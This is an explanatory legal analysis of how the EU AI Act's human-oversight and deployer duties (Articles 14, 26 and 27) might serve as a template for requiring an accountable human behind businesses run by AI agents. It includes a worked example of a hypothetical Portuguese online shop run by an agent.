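# The EU AI Act's human oversight and deployer duties as a template for requiring an accountable human behind AI-run businesses

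## AI-run businesses, accountable humans and the structure of the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. For the uses that lawmakers considered most dangerous, people must be able to oversee the AI system, the organisation that uses it must assign that oversight to someone competent, and a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. These rules best fit AI used as a tool, such as software that ranks job applicants while a personnel manager decides whom to hire. Software has since begun to make more of the decisions, which raises the question of whether the same duties could give every business operated by AI a human who answers for it.

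The software in question is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as ordering, paying or sending messages, with little human direction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent breaks a broad goal into ordered sub-tasks, calls on outside tools such as databases and web browsers, and carries out the intermediate steps without a person approving each one. Its actions have effects outside the program, such as sending an email or making a payment. The agent then evaluates the result and adjusts the plan. The paper's examples of business uses include agents that refund customers, rank job candidates and draft the rejection emails, check invoices against purchase orders and trigger the payment, or manage advertising campaigns.

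An AI-run business is one in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. The owner may be one person, a large retailer, or a company whose real owner is hard to find. Small trials already exist. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with one in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and it lost money doing so.

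The law punishes and deters through people and their assets. A court can fine a company or imprison a director, but an AI agent has no money of its own to lose and no body to imprison. When an AI agent sells unsafe goods or underpays staff, the law has to hold somebody else responsible. Usually that is the company, which is a legal person, meaning it can own things, make contracts and be sued, as a human being (a natural person) can. But a company with little money loses little from a fine, and if no human in it made or knew of the decision, the threat of a fine would not have changed anyone's behaviour. One remedy is an accountable-human mandate, a law requiring a business or AI system to have an identifiable person who has power over it and answers for what it does.

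### A product-safety law

The AI Act contains no general requirement that a human be accountable for an AI-run business. It is modelled on EU product law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks the product against legal requirements before selling it, documents the check and affixes the CE mark, and public authorities police the market afterwards. The Act applies much the same procedure to high-risk AI. It therefore regulates AI systems and places duties on those who make or use them, and it has no category for businesses run by AI.

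The two most important roles are provider and deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software firm that sells a purchasing agent is a provider, and the shop that uses the agent is a deployer. A retailer that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

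"Authority" is a loose requirement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain it as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used, without requiring technical control over its operation. An owner therefore does not stop being the deployer by handing everything to an agent, which would help a mandate for an accountable human. However, the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the definitions of both roles include legal persons. The Commission adds that employees acting under a company's instructions do not count as separate deployers, so the deployer of an AI-run business will often be the company itself, with no human named.

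What the provider or deployer must do depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act sorts uses into tiers:

- It prohibits a short list of practices outright, among them harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities.
- High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties, including human oversight. A system can enter this tier through Annex I, as a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. It can also enter through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and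 the administration of justice.
- Transparency duties, in Article 50, cover systems that talk to people or generate content, as well as emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. A customer must learn that the other party is an AI system, for example, unless that is obvious.

The Act imposes almost no duties on AI systems that are not high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes recruitment but not ordering stock or setting prices. In the mapping by Nannini and colleagues, a customer-service or sales agent mainly triggers the transparency duties, along with other laws such as data protection. A recruitment agent is high-risk, and a finance agent becomes so once it assesses people's creditworthiness. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones.

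The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a provider to escape the high-risk tier through careful wording. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing contradicted it. On this reading, a firm that advertises an agent able to run a whole company, including hiring, is selling a high-risk system. Splitting the work among several agents may not help either. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the draft treats a decision-making system and the agents that feed it data as one system.

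A shopkeeper who repurposes a non-high-risk agent to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, under conditions, without a new law from Parliament and the member states. It could in principle use this power to cover some of the work of an AI-run business, but the conditions concern the risk a use poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a routine task such as buying soft drinks would not easily meet them.

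The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent running on another company's model therefore falls under two sets of rules. The model's developer is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider and deployer are responsible for the system built on it. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. None of these rules requires a human to be in charge of a business that the agent runs.

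### What applies now, and what waits

The duties most relevant to an accountable-human mandate do not yet apply. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally titled, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies the system needs. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with the articles on oversight and representatives added.

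| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions; a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including the EU representative under Article 54 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by older systems; bans on AI-made non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material |
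| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including Articles 14, 22 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products and safety components under Annex I |

The grace period in Article 50 covers only the duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives 2 February 2027 as the date for one remaining part, the interoperability of watermark detection. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system had no grace period and has applied since August 2026.

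A more generous exemption covers existing high-risk systems. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a given type and model on the market before the high-risk duties start, further units of that type and model are exempt until the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers of recruitment agents, for example, therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027. How much they gain will depend on whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change, since developers now release new models every few months.

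The Omnibus also softened the one duty about human competence that applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the tier. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Even the original duty was a weak safeguard for a business with hardly any staff.

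### The Commission's position on AI agents

The Act does not use "AI agent" as a legal category. Parliament and the member states agreed the text before agents were in wide use, and in late 2025 people still disputed whether the law covered them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify because he worried that the definition of an AI system might miss what agents do on their own. The definition covers machine-based systems that work out from their input what outputs to produce, where those outputs can affect the physical or digital world. It gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, but does not mention actions.

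The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover" them. It also calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The Commission is very probably right about the definition of an AI system. The definition's list of outputs opens with "such as", so it is not closed, and an agent that places an order has made a decision that influences its environment. Nannini and colleagues check agents against each element of the definition and find that they meet them all.

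Even when a system meets the Act's definition of an AI system, its risk tier determines which duties apply. Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper mismatch between the Act and AI agents. The Act's design works if a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and responsibility divides neatly between human actors with defined roles. An agent that takes on new tasks and tools during use makes each condition harder to meet.

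Under the Commission's July 2026 transparency guidelines, agents that deal with people, for instance by negotiating contracts or making purchases, must disclose that they are AI and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". Of the rules that now apply, this comes closest to a general duty to reveal who is behind an AI-run business, and it is not limited to high-risk systems. However, the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. The duty falls on the agent's provider, who must build the disclosure into the system. The wording does not require the "person" to be a human being. The duty also excludes background exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a human, so two AI-run businesses could trade with each other without disclosing anything.

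### Five questions for any rule

A rule can mention human oversight, or even name a person, and still leave nobody actually accountable for an AI-run business. Five questions show where a rule falls short, whether it comes from the AI Act, older laws on other industries or the 2026 drafts on AI-run companies.

1. Is a particular human identified? A duty on "the deployer" can rest entirely on a company.
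2. Does that person have the power and knowledge to intervene? A name on a form is of little use if its bearer cannot see what the agent has ordered or stop the payment. Since a deployer needs no technical control, legal responsibility and the ability to switch the system off can lie with different people.
3. Does anyone with something to lose bear the consequences? This may be the named person, the owner or an insurer. A hired stand-in without money, fronting for a company without assets, deters nobody.
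4. Does the duty reach businesses based abroad? On paper the AI Act's reach is wide: it applies to providers and deployers in other countries where the system's output is used in the EU. Collecting a fine from a business with no office, staff or bank account in Europe is much harder.
5. Does anyone check? If no authority asks who the responsible person is until something has gone wrong, a business can ignore the rule for years at no cost, and the search for that person begins only after the harm.

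## What Articles 14 and 26 require of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which supplies a high-risk AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people who are able to carry it out. These articles are the closest the Act comes to requiring an accountable human, but they cover only high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants, and start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

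### How the duties came about

In April 2019 an expert group advising the Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal portal In Principle, describes the guidelines' three models of oversight. A human in the loop takes an active part in the process, and the AI system only contributes to it. A human on the loop monitors the system while it works. A human in command supervises from a distance and decides whether, when and how to use the system. An owner who starts a purchasing agent and checks the accounts once a month is at most a human in command.

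The guidelines had no legal force. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, turned the idea into draft law, and its Article 14 already had the main elements of today's text. The proposal required much less of deployers, then called "users", than the Act now does. They had to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The proposal mentioned the competence, training and authority of overseers only in a recital, a preamble passage that helps interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

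Both lawmaking bodies then sought stronger duties for deployers. In December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed that users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 renamed users as deployers and would have required them to implement human oversight themselves to the extent that they controlled a system. They would also have had to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using almost any system on the Annex III list. The final Act of 2024 kept the duty to assign competent people and added that they must have support. It dropped Parliament's express duty to implement oversight and limited the impact assessment to a few groups of deployers.

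### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

The general rule in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Because the overseers must be human, a company cannot comply by having a second AI system watch the first. The rule covers only what the design makes possible, so an AI recruitment agent whose control panel allows effective oversight satisfies it even if nobody uses the panel.

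Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards. This covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It doesn't cover purely commercial harm, such as suppliers losing money because an agent ordered far more stock than a shop could pay for. A mandate for AI-run businesses would need a broader purpose, since unpaid debts and broken contracts are among the most likely problems.

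Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a recruitment agent, a built-in measure might hold back every rejection letter until a recruiter confirms it. A measure for the deployer might have a recruiter reread a sample of the rejected applications each week. The provider can therefore leave much of the oversight work to the deployer.

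Because the required oversight increases with autonomy, an agent that acts on its own needs more of it than a tool that only gives advice. This makes compliance expensive for businesses that want to operate without staff. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that effective oversight can cost enough to undermine the main commercial appeal of agents, which is that they work independently.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the human overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

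- They can understand what the system does well and badly, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. A recruiter might need to know, for instance, that the agent often misjudges foreign qualifications.
- They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system tells them.
- They can interpret the output correctly, such as what a score of 80 out of 100 means and what it leaves out.
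- They can decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter could put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist.
- They can intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The drafters evidently pictured a person making decisions with the help of an AI system. The point on automation bias specifically mentions systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. Once an agent has sent a rejection letter, its overseer can only reverse the result or stop the system. Gardhouse and colleagues call the list naive when applied to agents, because it assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can feasibly halt or undo its actions.

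A provider that builds its agent on another company's model needs detailed knowledge of how that model behaves to help customers interpret outputs and detect failures. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's disclosure rules for model developers too general to supply that knowledge. Article 25(4) partly addresses this. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the law, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This applies to general-purpose models even under open-source licences. The two companies still have to settle the details, and a small software firm has little bargaining power against a leading AI developer.

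Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts during use in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, the Act excludes such agents from high-risk work, however many people oversee them.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match can do great damage in these areas, so the exception removes much of the rule's value.

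The two-person check is nevertheless the strongest form of oversight in Article 14, because it bars action until two people have confirmed the result, while the other paragraphs only require that someone be able to intervene. An accountable-human mandate could require the same check for an AI-run business's most serious actions, such as dismissing a worker or taking out a large loan. It would be too slow for hundreds of small purchases a day.

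The Omnibus lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements, including human oversight under Article 14, for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I. The Commission can do this only where the product law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not extend to Article 26.

### Article 26: people who do the overseeing

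The deployer's duties start from the instructions for use, which the provider must supply with every high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to include the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and the human oversight measures (Article 13(3)(d)). The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system as the instructions direct.

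Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these words, but Article 14 partly indicates what they mean. Someone who is not allowed to override the system or switch it off can hardly have the necessary authority, and someone who must check a thousand decisions in a morning lacks support. A company in which AI agents do everything else would therefore still need at least one capable human for any high-risk system it used.

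Suppose a staffing agency uses an AI recruitment agent exactly as instructed, and its overseer notices that the agent rejects nearly everyone over 50. The agency must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. Once it has reason to think that even correct use may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must stop using the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

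If the problem amounts to a serious incident, the agency must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful age discrimination could well qualify. If the agency cannot reach the provider, it must itself follow the Act's rules on how providers report incidents.

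The duty to suspend begins when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk, and a company whose only human looks at monthly sales figures will seldom have reason to suspect one. Such a company might be breaching its monitoring duty, but how closely it has to monitor depends largely on the provider's instructions. A provider that wants to sell its agent as maintenance-free has little incentive to require much monitoring.

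Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The logs could later show whether anyone intervened. But the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and when an agent runs on the provider's computers, the deployer may control very few of them. And if a rejected applicant takes a year to find out what happened and sue, the logs may already have been deleted.

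An employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a separate article entitles the person to an explanation of the system's role in it. None of these disclosures has to name the person overseeing the system.

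A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. All deployers must cooperate with the authorities.

### Staff knowledge and impact assessments

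The AI literacy duty in Article 4, which the Omnibus softened, also covers the stock-ordering and pricing agents that Articles 14 and 26 do not. It applies to a company's staff and to "other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems on their behalf", which would include a freelancer who looks after a shop's agents. The company's literacy measures must take account of what these people already know, the setting in which the system will be used, and the people it will be used on. The Omnibus also directed the Commission to publish practical examples and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to recommend common objectives.

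The Omnibus softened Article 4 but did not change Article 26(2), so the people who oversee high-risk systems must still have the competence and training they need. For every other system, the Act requires a company to help whoever works with the AI understand it, but does not require the company to have anyone work with it.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of AI that assesses creditworthiness or sets the price of life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may harm, how they implement human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs, including their arrangements for governance and complaints. Deployers must send the results to the market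 surveillance authority on a standard template and update the assessment when circumstances change.

Article 27 is the only provision in this group under which deployers routinely send an authority a description of their oversight, and few AI-run businesses would have to send one. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the duty leaves out employment management systems, private education, commercial biometrics and privately operated critical infrastructure, all of which can affect people's rights just as badly as the uses it covers. They add that an occasional assessment is poorly suited to agents that keep changing their behaviour.

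The Omnibus also reduced paperwork by letting deployers that have already carried out a data protection impact assessment refer to it or copy parts of it into the new assessment. This makes sense where the two overlap, but a data protection assessment may contain little about who can switch an agent off.

### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 26 leaves a large gap. In their reading, providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to achieve it, but deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but doubt that this general duty clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They say the monitoring duty requires only passive observation, and suspension when risks arise, so the only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent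 people.

Suppose the instructions for a recruitment agent require a trained recruiter to confirm each rejection. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a company could appoint a suitable recruiter, let the agent reject people without confirmation, and still comply with the law as long as it monitored the system. On the opposite reading, the company would break the law with the first unconfirmed rejection.

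The text favours the opposite reading. Article 13(3)(d) puts the oversight measures in the instructions, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take steps to use the system in accordance with those instructions. Article 26(1) does not exempt oversight measures, including complex ones, so a deployer that skips the confirmation step is not using the system as instructed.

Article 26(3) supports the same reading. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The freedom concerns how to implement the measures, and protecting it would make little sense if deployers could ignore them. On its own this would be weak support, because a clause that preserves a freedom does not normally create a duty. But Article 26(1) links the two by expressly referring to paragraph 3 when it sets out the duty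 to follow the instructions.

This reading also fits the rest of the Act better. Under Article 14(3), oversight "shall be ensured" through built-in measures, measures for the deployer, or both. If deployers could ignore those assigned to them, a provider could rely on deployer measures alone and comply fully with Article 14 even if nobody oversaw the system. Article 27 likewise requires deployers to describe how they implement the oversight measures according to the instructions.

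Practical guides tend to support this view. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German association for electrical engineering and information technology, lists implementing oversight measures as a deployer's task under Article 26(3). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), summarises Article 14(3) as making both the provider and the deployer responsible. Neither guide is strong evidence, because VDE sells consulting on the subject and does not discuss the opposing view, and AESIA's guide is not binding.

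The drafting history gives Gardhouse and colleagues some support. Parliament wanted an express duty to implement human oversight, but the final Act does not contain one. A court could infer that lawmakers rejected the duty, or equally that they thought the express wording unnecessary, because the text had included both the phrase about implementing the provider's measures and the duty to follow the instructions since 2021.

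Deployers probably do have to implement the measures. But Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the Act requires surprisingly little of the party closest to the system's real-world activities. The deployer's duty is only as demanding as the instructions, and the word "appropriate" leaves room for argument about how much effort is enough. A provider can also protect itself by telling customers to review every output, knowing that hardly any of them will. And a company that builds an agent for its own use writes the instructions it must follow.

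No court has settled the matter, because Article 26 does not yet apply. The Commission may address it first, in non-binding guidelines. When it published its draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, it planned further guidelines on complying with the high-risk duties, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A statement in those further guidelines that deployers must carry out the measures in the instructions would remove most of the doubt.

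### What the Act does not require of the overseer

Even on the stricter reading, the overseer falls well short of being the accountable human behind a business. Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not require the deployer to name this person to any authority, to the public or to the people affected by the system. Nor does Article 26(2) expressly require a written record of the appointment. An authority investigating a complaint can ask who was in charge, since deployers must cooperate, but it has no list to check beforehand, so a company could choose someone to name after the authority asks.

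The overseer is not personally liable under the Act either. The Act's duties fall on "operators", which covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. An employee who oversees a system for a company is none of these. If she ignores every warning, only the company breaches the Act, although her employer may dismiss her and other civil or criminal law may still apply to her.

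AESIA's guide is more demanding. It places final responsibility for an AI system's actions on the people responsible for it at the provider and the deploying organisation, and it requires a human presence at some point in the process. As a goal for oversight, this is close to an accountable-human mandate, but the articles themselves create no personal duty that an authority could enforce.

The overseer need not be a manager, director or owner. A junior contractor could fill the role, and the text does not require the overseer to live in the EU. The overseer needs enough authority to oversee the particular system, which may include stopping it, but does not need power over the company's money, contracts or other agents. Suppose an AI-run company uses one agent to hire warehouse workers and another to set their budget. The Act might require a competent person to oversee the hiring agent while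 nobody supervised the budget, even if the budget was causing problems.

Articles 14 and 26 also do not limit how many systems one person may oversee, or protect an overseer from dismissal for halting a profitable agent. The requirement that overseers have authority and support should count against the worst arrangements. However, a regulator would need time to investigate to show that a particular contractor, watching 40 agents from home, had too little of either.

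These gaps mostly disappear when the deployer is a human being. A sole trader who uses a high-risk agent and oversees it herself has the power to stop it, bears the deployer's duties and stands to lose her own money. They return when she forms a company, because the company becomes the deployer and the Act requires only that it assign oversight to a competent person, who may be someone else.

### The draft standard on human oversight

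Article 14 leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The standard will therefore matter more to most providers from day to day than the article.

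Human oversight has moved from draft standard prEN 18229-1 to prEN 18229-3, which makes older guidance confusing. VDE's article of February 2026 still places it in Part 1, together with logging and transparency. By March there was a separate Part 3, and the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), lists its scope as transparency and human oversight. In May, Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment under the title "Logging". The current draft of Part 3 no longer has transparency in its title.

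The German standards body, DIN, published that draft on 7 August 2026 for a public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment until 7 October. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC had allowed six of their most delayed AI standards to go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

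The table of contents of DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows where it goes beyond the wording of the Act. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, on reviewing who has been assigned, and on cases where humans cannot technically intervene in real time. Article 14 mentions awareness of automation bias, and the draft has a separate clause on testing for it. Another clause covers technically preventing biometric identification systems from releasing matches that nobody has reviewed.

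Retrospective review and the clause on cases where real-time oversight is infeasible matter most for AI agents. They suggest that a provider could, in some circumstances, meet the standard with a system that acts first and lets a person check afterwards. That is realistic for software that takes hundreds of small actions an hour. But "effective oversight" might then mean someone reading a report the next morning, which is soon enough to correct a mistaken shortlist but too late to stop a payment that has already left the bank.

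The draft also has clauses on when a provider may leave measures to the deployer and on how much residual risk this may create. Strict limits would make it harder for providers to pass the whole burden to their customers. But DIN says the document is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For a company that buys its agents, the standard would matter mainly through the instructions it receives.

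## Which duties reach an AI-run shop: a worked legal example

Suppose a company called Tidewell, registered in Portugal, sells household goods online from a warehouse in Porto. One woman is its sole shareholder and director. She rents an AI agent from a software firm, connects it to the company's bank account and email, tells it to make a profit, and stops paying attention. How much of the AI Act applies to Tidewell depends almost entirely on which tasks the agent takes on.

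As long as the company exists, Tidewell is the deployer. The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), includes companies and does not require anyone to work there, read the agent's messages or know what it buys. Company law may require a director, but Tidewell's status as deployer doesn't depend on her doing anything. Owning the shares doesn't make her the deployer.

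Much of what follows relies on the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published for comment on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But national authorities will probably follow the guidelines, and the draft contains dozens of worked examples, several about retail.

### Stock, prices and customer questions

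In the simplest version, the agent orders stock, sets prices and answers customers. None of these tasks is on the Annex III list, which the European Commission describes as exhaustive, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply.

Two footnotes in the draft cover borderline cases. Software that compares suppliers' offers is not high-risk merely because one supplier is self-employed, as long as it evaluates the offer and not the person. Tidewell's agent can therefore compare a self-employed candle-maker's price with a factory's. If it scored her personal reliability and stopped dealing with her because of the score, it would probably be selecting a self-employed person, which is a high-risk use. Software that sets prices for customers falls outside the employment category unless it also affects what workers earn.

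A physical shop without cashiers can avoid the high-risk tier if its camera software only recognises products going into a basket, because that does not use biometric data. The system would be high-risk if it also inferred shoppers' emotions from their faces or compared their faces with a database of suspected thieves.

The European Commission also states that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, because it does not change the system's purpose. Providers therefore cannot escape the high-risk tier by adding a human reviewer. It also means that removing every human from Tidewell does not make its stock agent high-risk. This is probably the biggest obstacle to using the Act as an accountable-human mandate, since such a mandate is meant to address the absence of humans.

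Two duties remain. The first is AI literacy under Article 4, which is a very small burden for a company with no staff. The second is the software firm's duty under Article 50 to make the agent disclose that it is AI. Paul, Weiss (2026) report that a notice buried in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough under the Commission's July guidelines, and that long or sensitive conversations may need repeated reminders.

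Article 50 places few duties on Tidewell itself. The most relevant is the duty to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines to include fake objects and places as well as people. If the agent generated a realistic photograph of the warehouse showing three times as many shelves as it has, Tidewell would have to disclose that the image was artificial. The agent also emails people who never chose to deal with AI, such as a supplier's sales clerk. The law firm Bristows suggests attaching an AI disclosure to every message the agent sends, since a shop can't easily list in advance everyone the agent will contact.

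The European Commission points out that the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also cover agents. Steptoe, another law firm, lists data protection, consumer and product liability law among the other rules that may apply. A customer whose kettle catches fire has the same rights against Tidewell as against any other shop, but neither Article 4 nor Article 50 entitles her to complain to a human.

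### Hiring, scheduling and dismissing staff

If the agent also recruits warehouse workers, plans their shifts and dismisses them, point 4 of Annex III becomes relevant. It covers recruitment and selection, decisions on the terms of a working relationship, promotion and termination, the allocation of tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, and the monitoring and evaluation of workers. It also covers self-employed people, so Tidewell cannot avoid it by using freelance packers.

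One of the European Commission's examples closely resembles Tidewell. A retail or logistics company uses AI to assign shifts based on workers' punctuality, customer ratings and how often they decline shifts. The highest-ranked workers get the most important shifts, while lower-ranked workers may get fewer hours and lower variable pay. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk and allows no exemption.

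A simpler scheduler might not be covered. Allocating tasks by availability, distance or a required qualification, such as a forklift permit, does not count as using personal traits. Some small decisions about the working day, such as moving a lunch break within a shift, also do not affect the terms of the job. However, the agent would be deciding on those terms if it significantly changed someone's regular hours or refused a request for leave, even if it based the decision only on availability.

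The system remains high-risk even if the owner clicks "approve" on each dismissal, because the Commission reads "decisions" to include those that a human formally makes while relying significantly on the AI system's output. The Commission also counts letting a fixed-term contract lapse as termination when AI drives the choice not to renew it.

From 2 December 2027, Tidewell must assign a competent human to oversee the agent's staffing work. That duty may not extend to stock orders and prices. Bristows note that a set of agents may count as one AI system or several, depending on whether the provider sells them independently or they work only as internal components. If a separate agent handles stock, the overseer has no duty to look at it. If one agent does everything, the scope of the duty is less certain, but the European Commission says that when a credit-scoring system has several purposes,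 the compliance assessment should cover only the high-risk one. Under the same approach to hiring, no one would be required to oversee the rest of the shop's work.

### The Article 6(3) exemptions

A provider can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk tier if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's examples include arranging interview times and checking a professional licence against an official register.
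- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by polishing the language of a manager's promotion report.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them. An audit of old, anonymised hiring records would qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as compiling attendance records into a monthly report for managers.

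A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. Most software that ranks candidates or workers does this, so it cannot be exempt.

These exemptions are of little use to an AI-run business because they mostly assume that a human does the main work. The second and third conditions require a completed human activity or assessment. For the fourth, the Commission looks at how close the task comes to "the final human decision", and no human makes that decision at Tidewell. A tool that only sorts CVs for a recruiter can be exempt, but if it sorts them for another agent that picks the candidate, the Commission would assess the two together and classify the combination as high-risk.

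The draft is unclear on how far this rule goes. One paragraph appears to deny the exemption to any system that forms part of an agentic set-up. Another applies the rule only where the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and a third keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable. Paul, Weiss adopts the narrower reading, under which the combined system loses the exemption only if, taken as a whole, it fails the conditions. That reading makes more sense, since the broad one would make an interview calendar high-risk merely because an agent opened it.

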